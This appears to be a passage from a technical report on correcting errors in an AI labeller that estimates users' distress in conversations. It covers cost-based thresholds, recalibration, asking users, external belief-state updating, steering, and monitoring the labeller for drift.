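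If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the controller should offer help when the chance of distress exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. The chance for users labelled "calm" is just below that, so the controller should leave them alone. If the true rate of distress rose from 10% to 12%, a "calm" label would leave a 5.3% chance of distress, and the best policy would be to offer help to everyone. A rule such as "help if the label is distressed" can therefore become wrong even if the labeller does not change.

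A labeller that outputs scores gives the controller more information than one that outputs only labels, once the team has recalibrated the scores. If half of the users who score about 0.3 privately report distress, the controller should treat 0.3 as 0.5. With enough reports, the team can estimate this correction for each range of scores or fit a smooth curve. Recalibration cannot distinguish two users with the same score, such as the joking and plain-spoken users in the earlier example, unless the system also detects the joking and adjusts for it.

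The controller can also abstain, for example by giving a reply that would suit either state or by passing the case to a person. This works only if the system can identify uncertain cases, and the forecasting experiment by Sicilia and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a model's own confidence is enough to identify them. The team should therefore base abstention on recalibrated probabilities rather than the labeller's stated confidence.

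Finally, the system can ask the user. Suppose that, as in the audit example, 40% of distressed users say they are fine when asked, compared with 80% of the others. The controller then has three options for the 922 users labelled "calm":

| Action | Distressed users missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| Offer help to everyone | 0 | 882 | 882 |
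| Ask, and help those who don't say they are fine | 16 | 176 | 496, plus the cost of asking |

Asking is the best choice if the question's burden on each user is less than about a third of the harm from a false alarm. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the users whom B misses may be the ones most inclined to say they are fine. A controller that repeats the question every few turns would also increase the burden.

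### Taking the labeller out of the conversation

Training a model to write pleasant replies can bias how it labels users' mental states, so one correction is to use a labeller that never writes replies. The simplest version is a separate call that casts the model as an outside observer and omits any warm persona or stored profile of the user. A stronger version uses a different model, such as a small classifier trained on private reports, which has had no preference training that could bias its labels.

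The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The same models criticised strangers more readily than users, but nobody has shown that separation makes hidden labels of feelings more accurate. Two results count against it. Separate calls that still gave the model the assistant's role did not significantly slow the rise in scores for emotional support, and observers missed more changes of mind on ChangeMyView than role-playing models did. A team should therefore check the labels from both arrangements against private reports before switching.

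Changing the question may help more than changing the role. Telling open-weight models not to check the facts removed much of their error about false beliefs that users had stated. This is the clearest evidence so far that changing a prompt can correct a label of a user's mental state, although stated beliefs are much easier to label than hidden feelings.

Separating the observer from the speaker also doesn't stop the speaker from influencing the evidence. If cheerful replies discourage users from mentioning their troubles, the transcript will contain fewer signs of distress, and even an unbiased observer will miss more of it.

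### Keeping the estimate outside the model

Systems such as DialogXpert carry earlier emotion labels forward as words, and a language model has to work out what they imply. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose keeping the estimate in a separate program that updates it by fixed rules. The program stores a probability b(s) for each possible state s. After an action a and an observation o, it first allows for the state to have changed and then takes the observation into account:

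b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over s,

b(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / (the sum of the same product over all states).

T gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and Z gives the probability of each observation in each state. A language model then chooses the next action from these probabilities alone, without access to the history.

For a labeller, Z would contain the sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of being distressed, and on each turn 5% of calm users become distressed and 20% of distressed users recover. The first step raises the chance to 12.5%. A "distressed" label from labeller B then raises it to 81%, while a "calm" label lowers it to 5.5%. The rules thus account for the labeller's strict criterion. They also counter label persistence, because the first step moves the estimate towards the usual rate on each turn.

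Chattopadhayay and Halder did not test users' mental states. In their first task, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or give up a few points to listen again. Each sound indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100, so opening a door after one sound loses 6.5 points on average. GPT-4o with the engine usually listened again first, and succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes. It succeeded in 32 when it had only the latest sound and in 32 when it kept a written summary of its beliefs, because in both cases it always opened a door without listening again.

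This is some evidence for gathering more information before acting, which for a conversational system could mean asking the user. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. In a separate run, the same set-up with the engine succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes. In the second task, a simulated attack on a computer network, the differences in reward were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers ran only two of six planned comparison methods (the plain model and the written summary) and three of ten planned variations on the set-up.

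The engine also depends on correct error rates and on errors being independent from turn to turn. If a user's state doesn't change, three "calm" labels in a row from B would lower a 10% chance of distress to 0.8%. But if B misses this user's distress every time for the same reason, such as a habit of joking, the second and third labels add no information, and the chance stays at 4.3%, where the first label left it. A team that uses such a program should measure how often the labeller repeats its mistakes on the same person.

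### Steering the labeller

A team with access to a model's activations could steer the labeller away from "calm" directly. In one experiment, steering changed replies, and in another, Holmov and colleagues' edits changed most of the targeted answers about users. Neither experiment tested whether the new judgements were more accurate. The closest test reduced attention to a disputed claim, and it clearly improved the acknowledgement of false beliefs in only one of ten models.

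If steering adds the same push towards "distressed" for every user, it works much like lowering the threshold: it will catch more distress and raise more false alarms. A team whose labeller outputs scores can get that effect more easily by lowering the threshold itself. Steering would be worth its side effects if the labeller outputs only words, or if tests showed that steering made the labeller better at telling distressed users from calm ones.

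### When the model, the users or the policy changes

All of these corrections rely on error rates measured in the past. If the labeller runs on a company's servers, the company can replace the model without notice. The rate of "distressed" labels might then fall because users feel better or because the new version is stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with human labels. The current labeller rescores these cases at regular intervals. Since the cases and their human labels never change, any change in the gap between the labeller's scores and the human labels must come from the labeller. To limit false alarms during continuous monitoring, the method places a series of small imaginary bets that the gap has moved, and raises an alarm if a stake of 1 grows to 40. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance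 of the stake ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40. The method runs one series of bets for each direction of change, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Li tested this on models that rate chatbot answers and summaries. On the answers, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the rater in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, a significance test repeated after every new case, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. For a model that labels feelings, the anchors would be stored conversations whose users had privately reported how they felt.

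Anchors can't reveal a change in the users, because the stored conversations stay the same. Detecting such a change requires new reports, and even then a repair may be incomplete. *PromptOps* (2026) tested automatic methods for retuning the prompt of a model that grades other systems. After a deliberate shift in the data, retuning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but in most cases the gains over the original prompt were smaller than before the shift. When the grader was a GPT model, the prompts that did best before the shift were not the ones that held up best after it.

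A new policy can invalidate a correction even if the same users write the same opening messages. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes this problem for models that grade replies, where a new policy produces different replies and the grader's bias may depend on the kind of reply. In the earlier controller example, the labeller over-reported recovery by 15 points after comfort and was accurate after a challenge. If the team measured the average bias while the controller used each half the time, it would subtract 7.5 points. If the controller then comforted everyone, the labels would show 55% recovery and the corrected figure would be 47.5%, but the true rate would be 40%.

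Guo and colleagues' weighting for controllers that learn from noisy contexts does not solve this, because it assumes that the errors average zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends testing each new policy by collecting some reference labels under it and checking whether their average difference from the corrected scores is zero. In the example, reports from a few hundred comforted users would probably reveal the 7.5-point gap. The team should then recalibrate, or stop quoting a recovery rate for the new policy.
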